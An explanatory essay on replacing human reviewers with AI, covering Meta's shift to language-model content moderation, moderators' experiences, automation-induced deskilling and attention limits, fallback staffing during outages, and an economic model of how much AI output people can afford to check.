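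At that stage, the company used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help its reviewers. When a model classified a reported post as harmless with high confidence, it removed the post from the queue, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Reviewers could then spend their time on posts more likely to break the rules. This kind of filter could relieve reviewers, provided that the model's confidence is justified.

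In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced a transition to more advanced models "over the next few years". The Financial Times reported that by June 2026 language models had replaced about half of all human review requests. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarise the newspaper's account. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) attributes the figure to Meta itself. The company planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. That is a share of review requests, so it does not mean that nine in ten reviewers will lose their jobs.

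Meta chose to make this change, whereas in 2020 the pandemic had forced one by causing a shortage of reviewers. The newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars a year and help pay for Meta's investment in AI. Meta denied that cost was the reason and said the models did the work better. The company did not use the saved hours to give its reviewers more time. Contract firms were the first to lose work, and *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta later laid off thousands of its own staff, including people who reviewed accounts and appeals.

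The case for the change rests mainly on the company's tests, in which the models made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and found 10% more violations. These gains would be useful if they held in practice, but they are smaller than they may sound. If human staff were wrong about ten removals in 100, 13% fewer mistakes would mean the models were wrong about 8.7.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports larger improvements on some tasks. Software for detecting sexual solicitation found more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught. The new models also cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the earlier systems covered about 80 languages. This wider coverage could be the most important improvement for someone threatened in a language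 that few moderators speak.

The headline figures and these examples don't show how the models handle rare, dangerous posts. An average across all content depends mostly on the most common kinds, so a model could be much better than people at spotting scams, slightly worse at recognising suicide threats, and still make 13% fewer mistakes overall. It is also unclear how much time the human staff had for each decision. A moderator with 15 seconds per video is easier to outperform than the same moderator with a minute.

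Some Meta employees thought the rollout was too fast. They told the Financial Times that the models still removed harmless posts or made them hard to find, that there was too little oversight, and that the company lacked good measures of performance. Meta rejected the criticism.

Meta's enforcement data provide a partial check on these claims. The figures in the table come from three of its reports, the newest of which is the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026.

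| Measure | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct removals, Facebook | over 90% | about 91% |
| Correct removals, Instagram | over 87% | about 92% |
| Views of adult nudity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Views of violent content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Views of violent content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

The share of removals that were correct did not fall as the models took over, and on Instagram it seems to have risen. This counts against the fear that automation would cause a general surge in wrongly removed posts, as it did at YouTube in 2020. But the average could hide brief failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that very briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals. Human reviewers also make mistakes, but a whole team rarely starts making the same mistake on the same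 day.

Meta credits language models with the fall in nudity on Facebook and attributes the rise in violent content to events in the world. The rise was the same size on both apps, which fits Meta's explanation, but a weakness in software the apps share could also explain it. Over a longer period, Facebook's figure has roughly tripled since the end of 2024, probably partly because Meta changed how it trains the people who label its samples.

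Meta also said in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI to help estimate prevalence. If the AI that measures a type of content misses the same posts as the AI that removes it, the published figure could fall while users see as much of that content as before. Having people judge a sample without seeing the AI's answers would guard against this.

Wrongly banned accounts may not show up in any of these figures. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged her accounts for fraud in March 2026. A week after she appealed, Meta told her its decision was final. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that celebrates Juneteenth in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn,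 but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened.

A Meta spokesman said that the company's older tools had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper asked about, so these cases are weak evidence against the new models. They raise more concern about appeals. Constantin writes that an automated system rejected Hanson's appeal, while Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against closed accounts. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition for human review. When a platform removes its appeal staff, some of their work passes to users, who have to prove their innocence without a person to review their case.

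The models also depend on people, much as Facebook's software did in 2020. Meta trained them partly on its reviewers' past decisions. Language models can follow a written rule without thousands of examples, so they need fewer of these decisions than older software did. But somebody still has to notice when a harmless word becomes a slur, or when drug dealers adopt a new emoji. Meta says its experts will keep training and checking the models, but it has not said how many of them it will retain.

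### What moderators say about working with AI

In 2025, Bloomberg interviewed 13 professional moderators for a story that The Star ran as *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*. Twelve said the AI tools they used made their jobs harder.

Kevin, who screened TikTok videos from sub-Saharan Africa and asked Bloomberg not to use his real name, estimated that the software was wrong up to 70% of the time. In one video it picked out a car's low fuel gauge instead of the speedometer, which read 200 kilometres per hour. It might also judge a young child to be 17. Kevin had to correct these errors and add detailed labels, which took time from more urgent videos.

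The condition for useful AI drafts explains how this can happen. Suppose a moderator needs 20 seconds to judge a video unaided and 5 seconds to check the software's suggestion. When the suggestion is wrong, the moderator still has to judge the video and then spend another 10 seconds correcting it. If 70% of suggestions are wrong, the average is 5 + 0.7 × 30, or 26 seconds per video. The tool would save time only if fewer than half of its suggestions were wrong.

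Zhanerke Kadenova, who worked for a moderation firm in Kazakhstan, said that about 80% of the suggestions she received didn't match and that her team no longer looked at them. Moderators who ignore a tool avoid automation bias but get no help from it.

Other moderators had to deal with the results of automatic removals. Michael Nkoko, who had worked for one of Meta's contractors, said that some of the AI's removals made no sense and led to a flood of appeals. His daily quota stayed the same, so the appeals "created more work".

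Thirteen people are not a representative sample, and moderators who expect to lose their jobs to a tool have reason to dislike it. They gave error rates from memory. The interviews took place before Meta's change in 2026, and newer models may make far fewer mistakes. But the moderators described specific problems that an employer could measure, such as the time they spent on corrections.

Automation can also spare moderators some of the most disturbing material. TikTok said its moderators had removed 60% fewer shocking or graphic videos because software was handling more of them. AI can turn upsetting images black and white, which researchers say is better for moderators' mental health. This counts as relief even if it saves no time, provided the software catches those videos as reliably as people did. Kevin said he and his colleagues suffered from depression, and he planned to leave within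 the year.

Several of the moderators worried most about children. Software can recognise a child in a picture, but they said it often missed grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse them. The messages can look harmless, such as an invitation to move to another app, and abusers trade advice on which words the software blocks. Roblox, a games platform popular with children, said in response to safety concerns that moderating all its text and speech by hand would take hundreds of thousands of people. It said an AI system for spotting early signs of danger had helped it identify 1,200 reports of possible exploitation. Both accounts may be correct, because software can find many cases that people would never have reached and still miss abusers who have studied it.

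### Tips that investigators cannot use

US federal law requires platforms to report any suspected child abuse they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearing house that passes reports to the police. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports, up from over 2 million in the previous quarter. About 2 million concerned photos and videos of abuse, and more than 660,000 concerned inappropriate contact with children, including cases in which a child appeared to be in immediate danger.

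New Mexico sued Meta, accusing it of failing to protect children from sexual exploitation on its platforms. In court in early 2026, state investigators testified that many of the company's tips about child sexual abuse material (CSAM) were "trash", according to *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026).

This is a clear case of displaced work. Software can produce another tip at almost no cost to Meta, but someone has to open it, work out whether it describes a crime and find out who was involved. If each of the 2.6 million tips took an investigator five minutes, they would occupy more than 400 people full time for the quarter. NCMEC sends many tips to police abroad, so investigators outside the US share the burden. The larger danger is delay, because a tip about a child at immediate risk may sit in the same queue as thousands that lead nowhere.

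Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, replied by blaming federal law for the excess. This explanation has some merit, because a platform that fails to report apparent abuse can face heavy fines, while one that sends a useless tip generally faces none. A cautious company will therefore set a low threshold for reporting. But the law does not prevent a company from having an employee review the material or add useful details before sending it, so it explains the number of tips better than their quality.

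Whether an employee has viewed an image can also affect whether US police need a warrant to open it. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a Meta employee opens an image and reports it, the police can usually look at the same image without a warrant, because they learn little that the company did not already know. If only software has examined the image, an officer may be the first person to see it, and a court may treat opening it as a new search, which normally requires a warrant.

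US courts disagree about when this applies. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to images that its employees had previously identified as abuse, but nobody at Google had opened the attachments. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that an officer needed a warrant to open them. Appeals courts in two other regions had allowed police to open files after similar matches. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), NCMEC had opened an email with four attachments, although AOL's software had matched only one of them. The appeals court that covers New Mexico ruled that NCMEC counts as part of the government for this purpose.

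AI could make the problem worse. The software in those cases compared digital fingerprints to find copies of images somebody had already seen. An AI model can also flag new images or conversations as suspicious. This might help a platform find a child whose abuse nobody has reported, but these flags are less certain than fingerprint matches, and no person has confirmed them. An investigator who needs a warrant then has to persuade a judge with the tip alone, and a tip with few details may not be enough.

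One remedy would be for Meta to have people check more of the material before reporting it. If each check took a minute, about 90 full-time staff could look at 2.6 million tips in three months, which is less than a quarter of the number of investigators in the earlier estimate. More would be needed in practice, because nobody should view such images all day and some tips contain many files. Meta says that people still handle high-risk decisions such as informing law enforcement "when required by law". With about 28,000 tips a day, people may be handling only the most urgent ones.

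The officials who called the tips trash were testifying for a state suing Meta, and their complaint does not show what share of tips is unusable. NCMEC's reporting form records whether the company viewed a file, so researchers could compare how often viewed and unviewed tips lead to an investigation or a child's rescue. In October, Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* that Meta had set aside an undisclosed sum for a $25 billion penalty in the state. The lawsuit concerned children's safety on Meta's platforms, so the penalty does not show whether Meta's tips help protect children.

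## Keeping attention, skill and spare staff after deployment

Facebook could call some moderators back to the office in 2020 because it still employed people who knew the work. An organisation that has relied on software for ten years may no longer employ anyone who does. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explains how this can happen even when the software works well.

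### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, but skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can settle a process at a new setting quickly with a few small adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. An expert who has spent several years only watching may perform like the novice. Because people take over only when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than usual, and lack of practice has left them with less.

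They also know less about the current situation. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over after an alarm has to act first and work out the situation afterwards. A dispatcher who receives a call from an AI call taker has a milder version of this problem because, even if the software's notes are accurate, the dispatcher has not heard how the caller sounded for the past two minutes.

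Employers install automation because it decides faster or better than people do, so a person cannot check each decision as it happens. At most, the person can judge whether the results look acceptable.

The first people to supervise an automated plant learned the job by hand, but their successors will not have. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants of her day were "riding on" the old operators' skills. A system can therefore look safe for years while the people whose experience keeps it safe retire. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. Few employers who buy AI to save staff time will have budgeted for this training.

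### Attention

Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. In a video surveillance simulation described in FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), participants missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours. Remote nurses do much the same job when they watch screens in case a patient climbs out of bed.

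Automation bias is a separate problem because it affects people who are busy and looking at the right thing, like the breast-screening readers and air traffic controllers in the experiments described earlier. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an eye-tracking experiment that may help explain it. People's eyes moved less during a bowel examination when software was marking growths on the screen, possibly because they were waiting for the marks to appear instead of searching for themselves.

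People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues ran a simulated baggage-screening task and reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, which adds that trained radiologists and airport security officers are also prone to this. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

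Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe several possible reasons why people miss rare targets. When targets are rare, people may give up searching sooner, need more convincing that an odd shape is a target, and be less drawn to features that targets usually have. Some misses may be slips in which a person presses "nothing there" out of habit.

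Automation can make this problem better or worse, depending on which cases people see. In the earlier example of a non-emergency line, 2% of all calls were emergencies, but the software's filtering raised this to 16% of the calls that reached people, which should make emergencies easier to recognise. Among the calls the software kept, which the supervisor audits, only one in 883 (0.11%) is an emergency. If the supervisor did no better than the players did with their rarest items, they would overlook almost three in four of the emergencies in the audit sample. This is probably too pessimistic, because someone listening to a whole call has more time than a player glancing at a bag, but the risk is another reason to check hospital records as well.

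### Skill

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths during colonoscopies. The clinics were in a randomised trial, so the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The data are consistent with a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

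Although a trial was running at the clinics, this before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so something else could have changed. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity for other patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations that met the study's criteria rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra work might explain the result. Doctors who hurry see less, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. But many of the new patients filled slots that screening had left empty, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of eligible examinations.

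The patients may also have had fewer growths to find. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That was below the rate before the AI was introduced, though the difference could be chance. Whatever reduced detection may therefore have affected days both with and without the AI. Doctors used to the software might have searched less carefully all the time, or the new patients might have been healthier.

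Doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 examinations in both periods. The harm to patients may therefore have been smaller than the main result implies, but doctors found only about 90 advanced adenomas in total, too few to be sure.

Sánchez found only this study when searching for direct tests of clinicians' skill after they had used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues published a second, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, in June 2026. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

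| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, and neither group was clearly better or worse after losing it. But the study was too small to rule out a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

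The doctors in the Norwegian study had stopped using AI by the final test, while those in the Polish study were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is removed. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it.

A hospital planning for outages should give more weight to the Polish result, because its staff will have been using the software until shortly before it fails. Neither study provides much evidence about what happens after ten years, which is Bainbridge's larger worry.

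### Which tasks to automate

How much the software does also affects how well people cope without it. Hospital software might flag abnormal readings, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or give it through an automatic pump. Each step leaves the nurse less to do and less to practise.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, most of whom worked on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The lumberjack effect is named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated and calculated how closely this ranking matched the ranking of people's results, on a scale from −1 to +1. More automation usually meant better performance while the automation worked (+0.51 on average), but worse performance when it broke down and people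 had to do the task by hand (−0.34 on average). With more automation, people also tended to know less about what was going on.

The trade-off was sharpest when software went from analysing a situation to choosing a response. In experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the averages were +0.68 and −0.90. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it seems to come from only two experiments. The method also uses only the order of the results, so it cannot show whether people made slightly more mistakes after a breakdown or many more.

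Most of the experiments used students, who had less experience to fall back on than a nurse or a controller would. Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed nuclear power crews in a full simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Crews with more automation did not perform worse when it failed, and they were more aware of the situation. Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test of the effect.

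Reviewers have more in common with the nuclear crews than with students, so the size of the effect in their work is uncertain. An employer can still use the distinction between analysing and deciding as a rough guide to which systems need the most preparation for failure. A controller who gets a conflict alert still has to choose a solution and so keeps practising, whereas a dispatcher gets no practice from a call that an AI call taker completes.

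### Posts and trainees

A temporary tool can become a reason not to hire without anyone deciding that it should. A call centre with ten vacancies installs software, and the queue shrinks. At the next budget, managers cut the vacancies because they look unnecessary. The centre can then no longer manage without the software, so it cannot easily drop a supplier that raises its price or whose product gets worse.

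Letting staff numbers fall is hard to reverse. Suppose a centre with 50 dispatchers loses 15% of them each year and stops hiring for two years. It will have about 36 left. If 22% of trainees fail, as in the national survey of dispatch centres, it must recruit 18 people to replace the 14 it lost. Experienced dispatchers have to supervise the recruits, and the centre has fewer of them than before.

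There is little direct evidence on how often this happens, because the evaluations of AI in hospitals and dispatch centres did not include a count of staff posts a year later. The Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots employed more people, but they had to meet a legal minimum for staffing. The FAA had enough controllers when its automation programme collapsed in 1994 because it had kept hiring.

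Trainees may also lose low-risk practice. A new dispatcher can learn to calm a caller and use the mapping system on noise complaints without much risk. If AI takes all the noise complaints, the trainee has to learn these skills during real emergencies.

Colonoscopy offers some evidence against this fear. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three doctors trained with AI to three trained without it. Each then did 1,000 examinations unaided. The doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. Those trained with AI also seem to have spent about a minute longer on each inspection, although over a third of the times were missing. They may have learned to look harder from the software's frequent marks.

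The study included 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to a training method, so one gifted trainee could account for much of the difference. The software also didn't take any patients away from the trainees. It flagged things on the screen while they did the whole examination, which is closer to having a tutor than to losing the easy cases. The result is encouraging for tools that give a second opinion, but it has little bearing on filters and AI call takers.

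Where software takes the easy cases, an employer can keep some back for trainees. Twenty routine calls a day at three minutes each would give a trainee an hour of practice on useful work.

### What the remedies cost

Suppose a team has 50 reviewers who each spend 1,600 hours a year on cases, or 80,000 hours in total. If software does a fifth of this work, it frees 16,000 hours a year, equal to the time of ten reviewers. The table gives the approximate staff time needed for several ways to keep the team able to work without the software.

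| Remedy | Example | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided work | Software off for one shift in ten | 1,600 |
| Planted cases, low rate | One for every 100 real cases | 640 |
| Planted cases, high rate | One for every five real cases | 12,800 |
| Rotation | A five-minute handover every hour | 10,700 |
| Drills | Four two-hour sessions per person | 400 |
| Staffing floor | All ten posts kept | 16,000 |

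Regular unaided work may not be enough to keep skills from fading. In the Polish study, doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced. If the AI caused the fall in detection, working unaided nearly half the time did not prevent it. Unaided work may help more if staff also see their own results and know that somebody is checking them.

It is more clearly useful for measuring skill, though that takes many cases. A clinic would need about 820 unaided examinations before the software arrives and another 820 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The four Polish clinics combined had fewer than 820 in each period. A department can therefore use this method to audit itself as a whole, but not to audit each doctor.

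Airports plant test cases because real threats are rare. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns straight away that it was a test. Becker and colleagues describe research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system, and screeners found the work more engaging. But data on screeners' performance with the system are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how well it works now.

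In one set of experiments, students looked for a letter T among Ls. When the researchers added 50 displays that always contained a target to 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, with almost no extra false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, detection of the frequently planted kind rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the rarely planted kind rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. An employer should therefore plant the kinds of cases that its software tends to miss, because those are the ones that people most need to catch.

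The experiments used one planted case for every five real ones. At that rate, the team of 50 would spend most of its saved time on planted cases. The team could spare the time for a rate of one in 100, but that may help much less, because the benefit seems to come mainly from making targets feel more common.

Other results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of cases with many targets, followed by feedback, helped people find rare targets, and these bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people read each scan. But a second reader doubles the reading time, so planted cases might still be worthwhile for a clinic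 with only one reader.

Bainbridge warned against faking machine failures, because operators would stop trusting the machine. Planting a difficult case and revealing it right away should be less likely to damage trust than secretly making the software give wrong answers. In a call centre, a planted call also keeps a dispatcher from real callers, so the centre should plant calls only in quiet periods and must make sure that nobody sends an ambulance.

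Attention declines within about half an hour, so rotating reviewers between tasks should help, but the research described here has not tested how often they should change. Moderators and radiologists can switch after any case without a handover, but a controller has to explain the traffic to a colleague, which occupies them both and may leave the colleague with a poorer understanding of it. Hourly handovers would use two-thirds of the team's saved time, so longer spells with a proper break make more sense for controllers.

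Drills with the system off are inexpensive to run. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach how a process behaves, but that people need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. Since nobody can simulate a fault they have not imagined, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Participants in the meta-analysis performed poorly after breakdowns, but none of its 18 experiments had specifically trained people to expect failures, so well-drilled staff might do much better. This is an inference, though, and drills held only on quiet days would not show whether a team can cope on a busy one.

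A staffing floor is a minimum number of people that the employer promises to keep. It costs the most on paper, but the employer can put the hours to use. Unaided shifts, one planted case in 100 and quarterly drills would together take 2,640 hours, or fewer than two of the ten posts. The other eight could cover breaks, training and sickness. The best evidence for a floor comes from Queensland, where deaths fell in hospitals that had to meet a nurse-to-patient ratio, although that law did not concern AI. The employer should count only staff who have recently passed an unaided test towards the floor, because someone who has never worked without the software adds little during an outage.

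### How many people an outage needs

Fallback capacity has to cover the busiest hour, because an outage can happen at any time. The calculation starts with the number of cases that people would have to handle if the software stopped, multiplied by the time each would take without it. Each case may take longer than it did before the software was introduced, since staff may be out of practice and have to write their own notes.

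The ten-person call centre described earlier normally receives three calls a minute. Suppose this rises to four at the busiest time, calls last three minutes, and the software completes a representative fifth of them. The queueing formula then gives the number of call takers needed to answer 90% of calls within 15 seconds.

| At the busiest time | Enough work to occupy | Call takers needed |
|---|---|---|
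| Software working | 9.6 people | 14 |
| Software off | 12 people | 17 |
| Software off, calls 10% longer | 13.2 people | 19 |

With only ten people at the centre, staff would be busy 96% of the time even while the software worked. In an outage, the centre would fall behind by 40 calls an hour if nobody hung up and calls stayed the same length. After two hours, 80 callers would be waiting. If the software then came back and demand returned to normal, clearing the queue would take nearly another hour and a half.

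A centre with 14 people on duty would do better, with the average wait settling at about 43 seconds in an outage, or just over three minutes if calls were also 10% longer. To keep meeting the standard with the longer calls, it would need five more people quickly. If each off-duty dispatcher had a 50% chance of being able to come, the centre would have to contact 14 of them to be 90% sure of getting five. Paying five people to be on call would be more reliable.

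The centre can also postpone work. Most of the calls the software normally takes are routine, so a recorded message could ask those callers to ring back the next day. The message would have to offer an easy way to reach a person, because some callers will have an emergency. Air traffic services can similarly hold flights on the ground, and a platform can hold new posts until somebody has checked them.

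Suppose software monitors 2,500 hospital patients through wearable sensors and then fails. Patients may deteriorate before it is restored, so staff cannot put off checking them. If each patient needed an extra five-minute check every four hours, the checks alone would fully occupy 52 nurses. No hospital keeps that many in reserve, so the hospital has to decide beforehand which patients to check first and which other tasks to drop. If it cannot find a safe way to do this, it is relying on the software to monitor too many patients.

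Organisations also tend to need help at the same time. A storm can cut power to a data centre and fill the emergency lines in the same hour. A call centre that plans to pass its overflow to a neighbouring county should find out whether that county uses the same supplier.

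## When checking AI is itself the overstretched work

When the job is to check what AI produces, more AI usually means more work, whereas a sepsis alarm does not bring a hospital more patients. A system that writes code in minutes leaves engineers with more code to review, and one that looks for security flaws sends more reports to the people who maintain the software. The number of people who can do the checking grows slowly because the skill takes years to learn.

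Oversight capacity is the amount of AI output or action that qualified people can properly check in a given time. Suppose ten engineers can each review eight code changes a day, for a total capacity of 80. If their colleagues write 60 changes a day, the reviewers are busy 75% of the time. If AI then helps the same colleagues write 180, the reviewers still get through only 80. The company has to delay the other 100 changes, hurry the reviews, release some code unreviewed or write less of it.

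Scientists have a similar problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how an AI agent called Co-Scientist gave the microbiologist José Penadés five possible explanations of how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance in two days of work. The top-ranked one matched an unpublished result that had taken his team most of a decade. Penadés recognised the answer at once because he had already done the experiments, but another laboratory would have had to test the ideas and could not safely have ignored them. When Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, two of the agent's three suggestions worked in human liver cells, and neither of his own did.

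### What it costs to do a task and to check it

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this problem into an economic model. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks. In the simpler version of the model, each task has two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until mistakes show ÷ expert's experience

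A company gives a task to AI when using AI costs less than a worker's wage. People can afford to check the result when checking costs less than the budget for it. As computing power grows, AI becomes cheaper than workers for more tasks, but the cost of checking still depends on experienced people's time.

Mistakes can take milliseconds to show, as when code fails to run, or years, as with a bad investment. The model's cost of checking covers this whole period, not just the minutes an expert spends reading, because whoever approved the work remains responsible for it. Experience lowers the cost by helping an expert foresee the result, but higher pay can outweigh that saving. If a check takes a typical expert three hours at $100 an hour, it costs $300. An expert with twice the experience needs half the time, but at $250 an hour the check costs $375.

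In the model, the gap is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. The table uses invented figures for 100 kinds of task.

| Kinds of task | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | 20 | 60 |
| People can afford to check the result | 50 | 45 |
| Both of these | 10 | 27 |
| AI is cheaper, but checking costs too much | 10 | 33 |
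| Gap in the model | −30 | 15 |

The fourth row matters more than the gap. In the earlier period, companies already have reason to automate ten kinds of task that they cannot afford to check, even though the negative gap looks safe. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the gap as a rough gauge of pressure.

They also claim that when people's ability to check declines, the share of tasks that are both automated and checkable must shrink, even as AI improves. The table is a counterexample, because that share rises from 10 to 27. Their proof shows only that the share's upper limit falls. Checked and unchecked AI work can therefore grow at the same time, so a company could truthfully report that it checks more AI output than ever, even if the unchecked amount is growing faster.

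### Why a company may skip the check

Suppose checking a piece of AI work costs $300 and would catch any fault. Without the check, there is a 1% chance of a fault that does $100,000 of damage, so the expected damage is $1,000 and the check is worth paying for. But if the company would bear only $20,000 of the damage, its own expected loss is $200, and it saves $100 on average by skipping the check. Customers and the public bear the other $800 of expected damage.

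Summarizing the research in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray explains that competition can add to the temptation to skip checks. A firm that checks everything may lose business to one that delivers sooner, and the difference in quality may not show for years.

Making companies pay for all the damage they cause would remove the $100 advantage. In the model, liability works by raising the budget for checking. But the result assumes experts' wages stay the same. If every company tried to hire more checkers at once, some of the extra money would raise the pay of existing checkers until new ones were trained.

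Unchecked work is not always harmful. The earlier calculation for AI drafts showed that skipping a check can be sensible when faults are rare and easy to fix. The model therefore estimates harm by multiplying the amount of AI work by the share that nobody reliably checks and the share of that work that departs from what people wanted. If AI does 1,000 tasks, 40% go unchecked and 5% of those go wrong, 20 tasks are done badly. With ten times as many tasks and the same percentages, the number rises to 200, even though the AI is no less reliable.

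### Fewer beginners now, fewer checkers later

When AI takes the routine cases, as described earlier, trainees lose practice that they would later need to check its work. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In the model, the long-run level of experience is:

experience = (time on routine work + time on practice) ÷ yearly rate at which experience fades

Suppose people spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and their experience fades by 10% a year. Their long-run level of experience is 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5. If AI cuts routine work to 10% of their time and practice stays the same, that level eventually falls to 2. At the same wage, each check then costs two and a half times as much.

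The decline is slow. Under the model's equation, experience would be 11% lower after two years and 38% lower after ten, so a company that reviewed its AI programme after one year would see the savings but little of the lost experience.

Practice can make up for the lost work, but in the simpler version of the model an hour of practice teaches exactly as much as an hour of routine work, so people would have to use all the time AI saved them for practice to keep experience at 5. In a fuller version, practice can be less useful than real work but never more useful. According to the paper, though, AI-generated simulations could be far more efficient than learning on the job. If that is right, the problem is much easier to solve than it is in the model. Nobody should assume it, but an employer could test it by training two groups differently and comparing how many planted mistakes each one finds.

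The experts who remain may also help AI take over more of their work, because their corrections become training data. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". Meta similarly trained its moderation models partly on its reviewers' past decisions. The effect on oversight is mixed, because the corrections may make AI more reliable as well as cheaper.

### How much of the model is evidence

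The model's conclusions depend heavily on what goes into it.

| Part of the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| More computing power makes every task cheaper to automate | Assumed |
| Wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power | Chosen outside the model |
| AI eventually becomes cheaper than people at every task | Derived from the first assumption |
| People do less routine work as AI improves | Assumed, with some support from employment data |
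| Experience falls unless people practise more | Derived from the assumptions about work and learning |
| Less experience makes checking dearer | Assumed |
| Fewer young people have jobs in occupations exposed to AI | Measured by other researchers |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI mainly replaced people's work, while employment held steady or grew where AI mainly helped them. This supports the idea that some beginners are losing the jobs in which they would learn, but suggests that the loss depends on how employers use AI. The study measured only employment, so it cannot show whether these workers will be worse at checking AI in ten years.

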